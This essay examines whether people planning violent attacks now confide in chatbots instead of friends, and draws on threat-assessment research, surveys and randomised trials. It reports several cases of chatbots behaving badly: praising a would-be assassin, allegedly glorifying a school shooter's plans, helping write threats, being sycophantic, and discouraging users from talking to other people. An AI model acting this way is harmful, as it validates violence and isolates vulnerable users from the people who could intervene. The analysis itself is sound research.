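People report mainly out of care for the person concerned, according to CREST, the British research centre that published UK interviews by Thomas, Grossman and colleagues in *Community reporting thresholds* (2017). Eisenman's American interviewees were also motivated by care, along with a duty to protect the public. Such care gives people a reason to report a friend if they expect the report to bring treatment, but a reason to wait if they expect it to bring armed police to the friend's door. Several of the Americans liked the idea of telling a therapist, partly because the therapist could then decide whether to involve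 the police.

### What people can do without reporting

Williams and colleagues asked people to rank six possible responses to a friend who might be considering violence. The top two were asking what the friend was thinking and giving the friend advice. Consulting another friend or relative, consulting a trusted outsider and persuading the friend to see a counsellor ranked in the middle, and calling the police ranked last by a wide margin.

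Some of Eisenman's interviewees wanted to talk to the person to find out how serious he was and to learn details they could pass on later if necessary. Others thought he might need reminding of who cared about him. It is hard to say how often talking dissuades someone, because people who give up a plan after talking to a friend rarely end up in any files. The FBI files show only that somebody had raised a concern with 52 people who went on to attack anyway.

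Someone close to the planner may also be able to keep a weapon away from him. Of the 63 shooters in the study by Silver and colleagues, 22 used a gun they already owned and apparently had not acquired for the attack. Another seven borrowed or took one from someone they knew. In these 29 cases, nearly half the total, a relative or friend could in principle have locked the gun away or refused to lend it. This would have been harder with the 25 who legally bought a gun for the attack, though a partner might still have noticed the purchase.

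A teenager who can't do any of this can tell a parent, who has more authority and may know the other family. Daniel's sister could ask him what he meant, find out whether he has bought a gun, and get their mother to press him about his drinking, all without having to decide that he is a would-be murderer.

### Listeners who encourage the attacker

Some listeners make an attack more likely. The Safe School Initiative found that in many cases other students were involved in some way. Pollack and colleagues' count of 198 bystanders leaves out anyone who had actively planned or encouraged an attack.

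Even some of the bystanders interviewed had done more than listen. One had discussed with several friends, including the future attacker, how the methods used in a recent school shooting could have been improved. The bystander took it for teenage bravado and assumed everyone else was joking too. The attacker was serious and may have come away thinking his friends approved.

Adults also find such company. One of the San Bernardino attackers found it in the neighbour who bought weapons, and a man faces a charge of conspiring in the attack at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. If a chatbot replaced a listener like these, no warning would be lost, because the listener would not have raised the alarm. The attacker might lose a source of encouragement or practical help, depending on how the chatbot responded.

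### Tip lines and other ways to report

A tip line takes reports about other people by phone, text or online, often without asking who is reporting. It is meant to reduce the fear of being identified. Pollack and colleagues recommend that schools offer an anonymous option among several ways to report.

Anonymity has drawbacks, however. Some of the people Eisenman and colleagues interviewed would hesitate to report without it, but others thought the police would not take an anonymous tip seriously. Anonymity also prevents the police from asking follow-up questions and leaves the caller wondering what happened. Most of the Canadians in the study CNA summarised preferred confidentiality, in which someone knows who made the report but protects that person's identity. They also wanted to hear afterwards whether they had done the right thing, and some expected to need counselling.

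Interviewees in both countries preferred to talk to a person, by telephone or face to face, at a time when authorities were setting up centralised online systems. Eisenman and colleagues were surprised that younger adults shared this preference. But all the interviewees were adults imagining a situation, and teenagers with a real worry may behave differently.

Nevada added a text service to its crisis telephone line in 2011, and young people's use of the line rose by 38 per cent, according to Williams and colleagues. About 137 young people a month sent some 3,600 texts. The line was for people in crisis, including those at risk of suicide, and the state did not advertise it as a way to report others. The figures therefore show that young people will ask for help by text, but not that they would text to report a friend who was planning violence.

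Williams and colleagues propose adapting the service to advise people worried that a friend may turn to extremist violence. The Nevada texters sent about 26 messages each in a month, far more than it takes to leave a tip. One woman in California told Eisenman and colleagues that she wanted a similar hotline, where a professional would help her judge how serious the danger was and, if necessary, call the police with her.

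## Why attackers tell anyone, and what a chatbot changes

Suppose Daniel had typed his remark about the manager to a chatbot instead of saying it to his sister. How much protection the manager loses depends partly on who can read the conversation and partly on why Daniel wanted to tell anyone. The chatbot may be enough if he wanted someone to hear him out, and his sister may then never learn of the plan, but he would still need a human audience if he wanted people to know his name.

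### Whether telling a chatbot is leakage

Leakage requires a third party, but Meloy and O'Toole count diaries and journals, which nobody else may ever open. One of their examples is the diary in which Sirhan Sirhan repeatedly wrote "RFK must die" in the months before he killed Robert Kennedy in 1968. They limit the term to what threat assessors and other professionals could discover before the attack. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* uses the broader term "leaking", but similarly requires that people who might disapprove be able to observe the behaviour while there is still time to intervene.

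Both definitions depend on whether a person could learn of the words in time. A chatbot is not a person, but its provider, the company that runs it, employs people who can read some conversations, so a chat on an ordinary consumer account probably counts as leakage. The same chat with a model running on Daniel's own laptop would count only if someone could get access to the laptop.

| | Who can read it | Does it answer? | Who can act on it |
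|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | Whoever finds it | No | Whoever finds it |
| Search engine | The search company, and anyone who sees the browser history | Yes, with information | Mainly the police, if they obtain the records |
| Friend | The friend, and anyone the friend tells | Yes, and may object | The friend, who can ask questions, hide a weapon or call the police |
| Chatbot | The provider, and anyone who opens the account | Yes, at any hour and often agreeably | The provider, which can close the account or report it |

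A chatbot most resembles a diary that a company stores and sometimes reads. A reporter for Mother Jones, an American magazine, interviewed five threat assessment leaders in the United States and Canada. The reporter noted that anyone can notice and report a worrying social media post, whereas usually only the provider can see a chat. One of the five leaders described about half a dozen recent threat cases involving chatbots, most in workplaces. Investigators found the chats only after opening the cases for other reasons, much as they might find a diary in a search.

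Even the provider may not read a user's chats. The terms of business accounts usually bar its staff from viewing the content except in rare circumstances. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) says that chatbots feel confidential but aren't, and that people using consumer accounts typically can't tell who may read what they write. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* found only one assistant, Google's Gemini, that prominently warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Users who believe nobody is reading will probably write more freely, which gives the provider better evidence. It also means that clearer warnings could send some users to a more private chatbot.

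Unlike a diary, a chatbot replies. *You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025) compares chatbots with films and novels that a few unstable people have built violent fantasies around. One example is *Taxi Driver*, a favourite of the man who shot President Reagan. The film was the same for every viewer, but a chatbot adapts its replies to the user. Allen stresses that such violence is very rare.

In one of the rare cases, Jaswant Singh Chail took a loaded crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill the Queen. That month he had told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin, and it replied, "I'm impressed", according to a court report in the AI Incident Database. Unlike a diary, the chatbot answered him, but its answer was very different from what most friends would have said.

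A chatbot can usually only reply to what it is told. Anything further depends on the provider, which may make a proactive referral, meaning an unrequested report to the police or another authority. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) proposes allowing such referrals only after a human has reviewed the conversation. So even a conversation that counts as leakage may not reach anyone who can help.

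Here it is better to count chats separately from leakage to people. If researchers combined the two, an attacker who told only a chatbot would count as a leaker even though nobody he knew had heard about his plan. The leakage rate could then stay the same while friends and relatives heard less.

### Why attackers tell anyone

Telling people about a planned attack makes the attack more likely to fail, so why attackers do it needs explaining. Meloy and O'Toole suggest that most leakage has several motives at once, such as excitement, a growing sense of power, a wish to frighten people, a wish for attention, and fear of what is coming. Some attackers can't contain their feelings and may regret the remark as soon as they make it. In a study of school shootings, the FBI also found that some attackers leaked their plans while trying to persuade friends or relatives to help them prepare.

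Meloy and O'Toole reject the popular idea that leakers generally want someone to stop them. They argue that a leaker who wanted to be stopped would have to expect to feel remorse, and they see little sign of such a conscience in many of their cases. This is their professional judgement, which they did not test by measurement.

Peterson and colleagues tried to test two of the possible motives using their data on 170 American mass shooters. If leakage is a cry for help, attackers with a history of suicidal feelings or counselling should leak more often. If it is a bid for fame, leakage should be more common among those who planned elaborately, staged a performance, studied earlier shootings or said they wanted to be famous.

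The results supported the cry-for-help explanation. Of the 53 attackers who had been suicidal before the shooting, 35 (66 per cent) leaked, compared with 15 of the 47 (32 per cent) with no sign of suicidality. Of the 49 who had previously received counselling, 36 (73 per cent) leaked, compared with 43 of the other 121 (36 per cent). After allowing for age, location and other factors, the researchers found that the odds of leaking were 7 times as high for attackers with previous counselling and 3.7 times as high for those with earlier suicidality. The uncertainty ranges were very wide, from 2 to 25 times for counselling and from 1 to 14 times for suicidality.

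None of the fame-seeking factors made a significant difference in the equivalent analysis. The original article reported an odds ratio of 11.9 for a fame-seeking motive, which would have been strong evidence of the opposite, but a correction, *Errors in Table* (2022), changed it to a non-significant 0.3.

The case against fame as a reason for leaking is weaker than this suggests. Only 12 of the 170 attackers had a clear fame-seeking motive, and 8 of those 12 had leaked. When analyzed separately, elaborate planning, performance and an interest in earlier shootings were each more common among leakers. These traits often occur in the same people, so their effects are hard to separate with so few cases.

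A link with suicidality also doesn't show what someone wanted when he spoke. People who have had counselling may be more used to talking about themselves, or have relatives who are already watching them. NIJ, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, nevertheless adopts the view that most leaks are a cry for help. Mary Ellen O'Toole said in an interview for LAist's *A former FBI profiler explains how leakage can warn* that leakage is sometimes a cry for help, but that since the Columbine massacre of 1999 it has also come close to bragging.

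An attacker can want help with his misery without wanting anyone to stop the attack. Charles Whitman killed 14 people from a university tower in Texas in 1966. Five months earlier, he told a university psychiatrist that he had fantasised about going up the tower with a deer rifle and shooting people. He also talked about his parents' separation and his violence towards his wife. The psychiatrist did not act on the remark, and later said that other students often made similar references to violence.

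### Which motives a chatbot could satisfy

A chatbot could probably satisfy someone who mainly wants to be heard, because it is agreeable, answers at any hour, however often the subject comes up, and won't tell the family. Christakis notes that millions of people already use chatbots in place of confidential relationships, to talk about such things as symptoms and grief. If Peterson and colleagues are right about the cry for help, the attackers most likely to leak may also be among those most likely to turn to a chatbot.

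But someone who wants another person to step in would soon find that the chatbot can't come round, take the gun away or drive him to a hospital. He might then tell a person as well. If the chatbot only kept him company, he might put off that conversation or feel no need for it.

A chatbot could also absorb remarks that people make when they can no longer contain their fear or excitement. These remarks are often impulsive, so it matters who is available at the time. If Daniel is holding his phone when the feeling comes, he can type the remark at once, and the feeling may have passed by the time he next sees his sister.

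Some attackers talk or write about their plans to work themselves up. George Sodini, who shot the women at the Pittsburgh gym, blogged about his plan for months. He wrote that the blog was helping him justify the plan and was "only for confidence to do this". A chatbot could build an attacker's confidence more than a blog if it praised what he wrote. One practitioner quoted by Mother Jones has seen insecure people feel powerful because a chatbot gave them technical information and because they felt they were getting away with something. Such people could get the excitement from a chatbot that others get from shocking a friend.

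Attackers who want fame need an audience. The night before Maurice Clemmons killed four police officers in a coffee shop near Seattle in 2009, he told people to watch television the next day because he was going to shoot some police. Telling only a chatbot would not have led anyone to watch. According to CNA, attackers are increasingly motivated by fame, which should make it harder for a chatbot to replace their leakage to other people.

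However, a chatbot can offer an imitation of fame. The survivors and families suing OpenAI over the February 2026 attack at Tumbler Ridge allege that ChatGPT wrote the attacker, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a mock news story and an encyclopaedia entry based on her desire to kill. They also allege that it told her that people would worship her if she killed enough victims, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026).

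An FBI complaint alleges that she also spent months discussing the attack with a person on the messaging platform Discord, and that the two tried to livestream it (Shen, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms*). If the allegations are true, the chatbot did not replace a human audience, though she chose someone who would not raise the alarm.

Nobody can frighten a chatbot, so confiding in one can't satisfy a wish to intimidate people. But a chatbot can help someone write threats. In one recent case described to Mother Jones, a person used one to write threatening material quickly, then sent it to the targets from at least ten email accounts. Using a chatbot this way gives the targets more warning.

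An attacker who needs practical help will still have to ask people for much of it, as the Columbine attackers did when they had a friend buy them a gun. But one who can get technical advice from a chatbot has one less reason to ask a knowledgeable friend, who might wonder why he wanted to know.

Someone who carelessly mentions a plan over a drink isn't looking for a listener, so a chatbot replaces that remark only if he is at home typing instead of out drinking. Chats can also reveal plans by accident, as when someone leaves a conversation open on a shared computer.

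### Four hypotheses

Different attackers want different things, so chatbots could have several effects at once. Here are four, with what we should expect to see if each is common:

| Hypothesis | Telling people | Diaries and searches | Time from idea to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement: the chatbot takes the place of a person | Falls, especially private remarks | Little change | Little change |
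| Addition: the user would have told nobody, or tells people as well | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Replacement of private search and writing | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Acceleration of planning | Similar share, but less time to act | Could rise or fall | Shortens |

If chatbots replace people as confidants, investigators should find attackers who stated their intent in chats but told friends and relatives nothing. That pattern would not prove displacement, since some of these attackers would have kept quiet anyway. To judge what they would have done without a chatbot, we also need survey and trial evidence about how ordinary users confide.

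Chatbots could help prevention if what attackers confide to them adds to what they tell other people instead of replacing it. Mother Jones suggests that long conversations about violence widen the scope of leakage and could reveal more warning signs than social media did. A man who would once have brooded in silence now leaves a detailed account of his thoughts on a company's servers, but this helps only if somebody reads it and does something useful.

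Using a chatbot instead of a diary or a search engine changes who might come across the plan. A parent can find a notebook in a bedroom, but may not be able to open a password-protected account. The chatbot's provider gets a record of both the plans and the feelings behind them, which could be clearer than a list of searches.

Some practitioners worry most that chatbots may speed up the move toward violence. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that practitioners were seeing "facilitated fixation", in which a vulnerable person looks for validation of his feelings and gets it from a chatbot. She said the chatbot also lets him research weapons and surveillance and, within minutes, put together a plan he could not have made alone.

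Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with users more than they should. Relatives and friends often push back against violent ideas, and *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) argues that conversations with chatbots reduce this resistance. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), by the extremism research organisation ISD, describes chatbots as a new environment for radicalisation because they hold private, sustained one-to-one conversations.

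But the evidence for acceleration is thin. The practitioners are describing cases that had already become alarming, and nobody has compared the people involved with similar people who did not use a chatbot. ISD tested how chatbots respond to extremist themes, not whether their users plan attacks faster. Varga calls several of the mechanisms extensions of existing theory. Varga also founded a company that developed software for monitoring conversations with AI. One of Varga's own examples, a 16-year-old who stabbed three girls at his school in Finland, used ChatGPT over about six months of preparation, which is not rapid. He might have taken longer without it, or given up, but we can't tell from his case alone.

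Varga also claims that radicalisation through a chatbot gives threat assessors nothing to observe until very late. That may be true of some people, but others who use chatbots can still show warning signs elsewhere. Van Rootselaar had a history of involuntary hospitalisation, and police had at one point taken guns from her home.

### What displacement would cost

In a simple model, the chance that people stop a planned attack is *s* × *a*. Here *s* is the share of people planning attacks who tell at least one other person, and *a* is the chance that at least one of those listeners acts in a way that stops the attack.

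Suppose 1,000 people are planning attacks that will go ahead unless somebody stops them. Six hundred of them tell someone, which is within the range that studies of leakage report. Listeners stop 40 per cent of those 600 attacks, or 240, which is 24 per cent of the total. The 40 per cent figure is invented, because studies of completed attacks leave out the ones that were stopped.

Suppose 100 of the 600 instead confide only in a chatbot. The share who tell a person falls from 60 to 50 per cent, and people stop 200 attacks instead of 240, so 40 more go ahead. To make up for this, the provider would have to get 40 of those 100 attacks stopped.

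The break-even rate stays the same however many people move to chatbots. If 300 moved instead of 100, people would stop 120 fewer attacks, so the provider would need to stop 120 out of 300, which is again 40 per cent. The provider has to stop the same share of attacks as the listeners it replaces would have, and that share is small if those listeners would nearly always have done nothing.

Additions make the provider's task easier. Suppose 200 of the 400 people who would have told nobody now confide in a chatbot. The provider then has 300 cases it could catch, and needs to stop only 40 of them, about 13 per cent, for the total to be no worse than before. With *d* displaced cases and *n* new ones, the break-even rate is *a* × *d* / (*d* + *n*).

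The table repeats the calculation for listeners who are less or more likely to stop an attack:

| Chance that a listener stops the attack | Stopped by people when 600 tell someone | Stopped by people when 500 do | Provider's break-even rate, 100 displaced cases only | Break-even rate with 200 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 50 | 10% | 3% |
| 40% | 240 | 200 | 40% | 13% |
| 70% | 420 | 350 | 70% | 23% |

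Suppose the provider's systems flag 80 per cent of these conversations, reviewers refer half of the flagged ones to the police, and the police stop half of the attacks referred to them. The provider then "catches" 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of cases. That would stop 20 of the 100 displaced attacks, fewer than the 40 that displacement lost, so the public would be worse off than before. But if the 200 people who would have told nobody also confide in the chatbot, the provider would stop 60 of 300 attacks, 20 more than displacement lost. Whether the public is safer overall therefore depends on how many users would otherwise have stayed silent.

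This counts only attacks. It leaves out the much larger number of harmless people whose conversations a provider might report, and anyone a chatbot talks into or out of violence.

The model also doesn't account for how many people an attacker tells, although some tell one friend and others tell five. If each listener independently has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the attack, two listeners together have a 36 per cent chance and three have a 49 per cent chance. An attacker who replaces one of his three listeners with a chatbot still counts as having told someone, but the chance that people stop him falls from 49 to 36 per cent. If he replaces his only listener, the chance falls from 20 per cent to zero.

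Real listeners do not act independently, because people who know that others have heard may leave it to them to act. Gaining or losing a third listener may therefore make less difference than the calculation assumes.

It also matters which listeners chatbots replace. The loss of warning is small if the people who move to chatbots would otherwise have told a friend who laughed it off, but larger than the average suggests if they would have told a worried sister months in advance.

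Acceleration could do harm even without displacement. Suppose all 600 people still tell someone, but faster planning leaves listeners less time and cuts their chance of stopping the attack from 40 to 30 per cent. Listeners then stop 180 attacks instead of 240, so 60 more go ahead, compared with 40 more in the displacement example. A study that counted only how many attackers had told someone would find no change.

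## Whether confiding in chatbots reduces confiding in people

Researchers test whether chatbots replace human listeners by comparing people who use chatbots more with people who use them less, or by asking some users to stop. The studies below measured loneliness, time spent with others, and where people turn when they are distressed or suicidal. None measured whether people who tell a chatbot about planned violence tell other people less.

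On those measures, some evidence suggests that chatbots displace contact with people. The best evidence is a randomised trial in which people who gave up AI for two weeks had more in-person contact with others. But the trial did not record what they confided, and several surveys suggest that many people talk to chatbots in addition to doctors, therapists and friends.

### How many people confide in chatbots, and who else knows

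By late 2025, 19.2 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, according to a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). A similar survey a year earlier had found 13.1 per cent. The question covered advice or help when "feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed", according to *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a press release from RAND, which ran the survey.

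Nearly two-thirds of these users (63.3 per cent) had told nobody that they used a chatbot in this way, though they may have told someone about their distress without mentioning the chatbot. The secrecy still matters for prevention, because parents who don't know about these conversations have no reason to ask about them.

Young people who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.89 times the odds of having used a chatbot, compared with other young people. This looks more like using chatbots in addition to doctors than in place of them. However, people in greater distress have more reason to use both, which could hide a fall in how much each of them tells a doctor.

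Adults also rely mainly on people they know. For *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025, using an online panel that was not nationally representative. About 35 per cent used AI at least weekly for mental health concerns. Asked to choose up to three sources of support they usually turned to, 1,078 respondents picked family, 1,046 picked friends and 343 picked generative AI tools. The article says respondents would turn to family and friends first, but those two figures total more than 1,805, so they must include second and third choices.

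The researchers also asked 511 AI users who had at some time seen a mental health professional whether they had done so more or less often since they began using AI:

| AI users who had ever seen a professional | Number | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 511 | 28% | 57% | 14% |
| Seeing one now | 172 | 16% | 59% | 26% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 35% | 57% | 9% |
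| Heavy AI users | 83 | 51% | 37% | 12% |

Of the 145 people (28 per cent) who reported fewer visits, 118 were no longer seeing a professional at all. This may not be evidence of displacement, because the visits could have stopped before the person turned to AI. Someone who finished a course of therapy in March and tried ChatGPT in May could truthfully answer that he now sees a therapist less. Someone who lost his health insurance might have turned to AI because he could no longer afford the visits.

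Among people still in treatment, more reported an increase in therapy visits than a decrease, which is consistent with chatbots adding to therapy rather than replacing it. But that group excludes anyone who quit therapy because of AI. Heavy users are the most worrying group because half of them reported fewer visits, though there were only 83 of them and they may have had more trouble finding or keeping a therapist.

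Ueda and colleagues asked only about professionals, not friends. Few mass shooters who leak their plans tell a professional, so a fall in therapy visits would remove fewer warnings than a similar fall in conversations with friends.

### Why people choose the chatbot

Confiding in a chatbot can replace confiding in a person or add to it, depending partly on what kept the user from talking to a person. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, studied this among people with serious mental health problems. They analysed Reddit posts and used the findings to design a survey of 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support in the past year. About half of the respondents had had suicidal thoughts in that time.

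The most common reason participants gave for choosing AI over a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62.4 per cent). About half feared judgement or misunderstanding. Fewer cited the cost of professional help (30.7 per cent) or said they had nobody they trusted to talk to (40.1 per cent). Even if everyone in that last group also worried about being a burden, at least 45 of the 202 participants had that worry without saying they lacked someone to trust. One participant, who was in therapy, used AI to get through panic attacks because they didn't want to burden or worry anyone.

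These answers could support either hypothesis. Someone who has always hidden his distress to protect his family might have told nobody before chatbots existed, in which case his chats don't replace confiding in a person. But people who hide their distress sometimes tell someone when it becomes unbearable. If a chatbot gives him enough relief to get through the night, he may never call his brother.

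Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed only people who had used AI for support, and 71.3 per cent of them were in therapy or on psychiatric medication. Most of those in care, and most of those outside it, reported replacing some care with AI. For 16.3 per cent of participants, AI was the only support they used, and 70 per cent of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Varadarajan and colleagues state that their data cannot show whether AI had replaced other support or filled a gap. They also had no comparison group of similar people who had not used AI for support.

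*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), another analysis of Reddit posts, found that people used chatbots alongside friends and therapists and sometimes instead of them. Some also used a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation. In those cases, confiding in the chatbot could make confiding in a person more likely, which neither hypothesis covers.

### Suicidal thoughts

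Telling someone about suicidal thoughts is probably the closest thing to leakage that researchers have studied in connection with chatbots. In both cases, the speaker reveals a possible plan to kill themselves or others, and the listener may feel obliged to tell someone else.

*Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety how likely they would be to seek help from various sources if they had suicidal thoughts. Participants were less likely to turn to a chatbot than to friends, relatives or professionals. Their willingness to use a chatbot was not correlated with their willingness to go to people they knew or to professionals. If chatbots simply replaced people, the participants most willing to use one should have been less willing to approach a person.

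The results differed when the researchers looked at each source separately and adjusted for how readily each participant sought help in general. Participants who were more willing to tell a chatbot were less willing to tell friends but more willing to tell a partner. This is consistent with chatbots replacing friends as confidants while adding to partners. With 58 people and many possible comparisons, either result could be due to chance. The participants were also predicting what they would do. And people who already find it hard to talk to friends may prefer a chatbot for that reason.

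*Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use*, a British survey, looked at ordinary internet use rather than chatbots. It found that 87.8 per cent of patients who had gone online in connection with suicide had told someone about their suicidal thoughts, compared with 72.8 per cent of other patients. So going online did not stop most patients from confiding in people.

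But the patients who went online also had more frequent and more intense suicidal thoughts, which could have led them both to search and to talk. Similar patients without internet access might have told people even more often. Everyone in the sample was also a patient, and so had professionals to tell.

Symptom severity can also skew survey results in the other direction. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) notes that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. If the same people use chatbots most, a survey will find that heavy users confide in others less, even if chatbots have not changed how much they confide.

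### Loneliness as a cause and as an effect

An example shows how large this kind of error can be. Suppose 500 chatbot users have few friends and 500 have many. Thirty per cent of the isolated users and 80 per cent of the sociable ones confide in people, and confiding in a chatbot doesn't change either figure. Sixty per cent of the isolated users confide in a chatbot, compared with 30 per cent of the sociable ones.

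| | Confide in a chatbot | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated users | 300, of whom 90 confide in people | 200, of whom 60 confide in people |
| Sociable users | 150, of whom 120 confide in people | 350, of whom 280 confide in people |
| Share who confide in people | 210 of 450 (47%) | 340 of 550 (62%) |

People who confide in a chatbot are 15 percentage points less likely to confide in a person, although the chatbot has displaced nothing.

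There is some evidence that isolated people turn to chatbots more. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters. Those with fewer close friends and relatives were more willing to share personal matters with the characters. The link was weak. People whose networks were one standard deviation larger were, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation less willing to share (a standardised coefficient of −0.10).

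Users of ordinary AI tools may differ. In Ueda and colleagues' survey, people with no close friend to confide in were no more likely than others to use AI for mental health concerns.

Following the same people over time can help separate cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, users who were more willing to share personal matters with the characters spent less time with other people in person (standardised coefficient −0.15). A user more willing to share than 84 per cent of the group would be expected to be at about the 44th percentile for time spent with people in person, slightly below the typical user.

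This fits displacement, and the article's subtitle attributes lower well-being to reduced contact with people. But the researchers asked about time spent with people in person only in the second survey, so they cannot show that it fell after users began confiding in chatbots. A user might have lost touch with friends before the first survey and kept talking to chatbots because he was alone. To test which came first, the researchers would have needed to measure contact in both surveys and check whether greater openness with chatbots in the first predicted a later fall in contact.

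The survey also measured contact with a single question about the past week, which left out phone calls and messages. An hour with colleagues counted as much as an hour with a close friend, though a person is far more likely to confide in the friend. Users reported how open they felt with chatbots, which does not show what they had told the chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure between those who returned and those who did not.

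### What happens when people start or stop using AI

Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not removes the problem that people may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely. The two groups should be about equally lonely at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. It found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a bigger impact on their relationships, but this measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike.

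The trial does not support the idea that talking to a chatbot displaces talking to people, but it was not well suited to detecting such an effect. Both groups had to spend at least ten minutes on their task, so comparing them could not show the effect of losing time they might have spent with other people. With 183 participants, the trial could also easily have missed a small effect. Finally, the study paid participants to talk to a chatbot, and people who seek one out themselves may use it quite differently.

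In a newer trial, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*) assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

The 14-day group reported interacting in person more often than the one-day group, by 0.18 of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile. In daily reports, the 14-day group also interacted with more people, and the gap widened over the two weeks. Its loneliness fell by 0.1 of a standard deviation relative to the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after the trial ended.

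Participants gave several possible reasons. In the 14-day group's written answers, 7.7 per cent described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Others mentioned having more free time or paying more attention during conversations. About 42 per cent reported little or no change in their social lives.

Reverse causation can't easily explain these results, because the researchers randomly assigned who gave up AI. But participants knew which group they were in, so those giving up AI may have made a special effort to see friends, or just reported that they did. More people dropped out of the one-day group than the 14-day group, though the results were similar when the researchers allowed for this. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded those most attached to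 it.

The bigger limitation here is that participants rarely confided in AI. More than four-fifths used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of the topics in the collected conversations. The trial is good evidence that AI displaces some contact with people, but it doesn't show whether anyone told a friend something they would otherwise have told ChatGPT.

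Even so, the result matters for leakage, because people often reveal things in conversations that began about something else. Suppose Daniel asks a chatbot to help with his job applications instead of asking his sister. He never mentions the manager to the chatbot, but he spends one fewer evening with his sister, when the remark might have slipped out. She would also have fewer chances to notice his fixation or his drinking. This would reduce warnings even though Daniel had confided nothing in the chatbot, so it would not count as displacement in the sense used here. Investigators who searched his chats afterwards would not learn why his sister had given no warning.

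### Whether people come to prefer the chatbot

Two weeks is short compared with the months or years some attackers spend planning. If each good experience with a chatbot makes confiding in people less appealing, chatbots could increasingly replace human confidants.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that confiding in chatbots does reduce confiding in people, often by accident. In its account, people usually begin with routine tasks, mention something personal along the way and receive a warm reply, which can make them more likely to choose AI next time and less likely to choose a person. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) likewise reports that AI support shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose it.

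In an experiment reported in *Tailored to you* (2026), participants who had spent about a week asking a chatbot for advice were more comfortable asking it than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. The gap between the chatbot and friends was about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Participants who used an ordinary chatbot, or one that remembered earlier conversations, had become less comfortable asking people, but there was no similar decline among those whose chatbot drew on a survey about them. Every group used a chatbot, so it is hard to be sure that the chatbot caused the decline. People may also feel comfortable asking a chatbot for advice and still take their worst problems to a friend.

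A chatbot's replies may also affect whether users confide in people. The title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) states its main finding. If a user's friends argue with them and a chatbot agrees, talking to the friends may come to feel like hard work. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described AI companions that encouraged them to put the relationship with the companion first. When one user's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 54 per cent of participants reported that an AI had done at least one of three things: discouraged them from talking to other people, encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, or reinforced an unfounded belief.

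On the other hand, Ueda and colleagues found that AI users liked AI more than non-users did but thought equally well of human counsellors. If that holds for friends too, people may start talking to a chatbot without giving up anyone they already talk to. But people with limited time or need to talk could still tell their friends less.

### From distress to planned violence

The findings on distress are relevant to planned violence partly because people in distress can also be planning attacks. Many attackers are in a personal crisis, and those who have been suicidal seem more likely to leak their plans. An attacker who tells a chatbot that he wants to die may naturally go on to say whom he wants to kill. If chatbots replace conversations with other people about suicidal feelings, those people could also miss the violent remarks that come up in the same conversations.

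Some of the reasons people choose a chatbot also apply to those planning violence. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 21.3 per cent were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One feared that nobody would look after her husband, who had Alzheimer's, if a hospital admitted her. A man planning to shoot his colleagues has much more to fear from telling someone, so a chatbot that seems private might appeal to him even more.

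But the same fear makes it more likely that he would otherwise have told nobody, in which case his chats don't replace confiding in a person. It could also keep him from confiding in the chatbot if he expects the company to call the police.

The wish not to be a burden, the most common reason for choosing AI in the survey, probably applies less to people planning violence, because it depends on caring how the listener will feel. Some attackers want to spare their families, but those who reveal their plans to frighten or impress people don't have that concern. Chatbots may therefore replace many sad conversations but very few boasts or threats.

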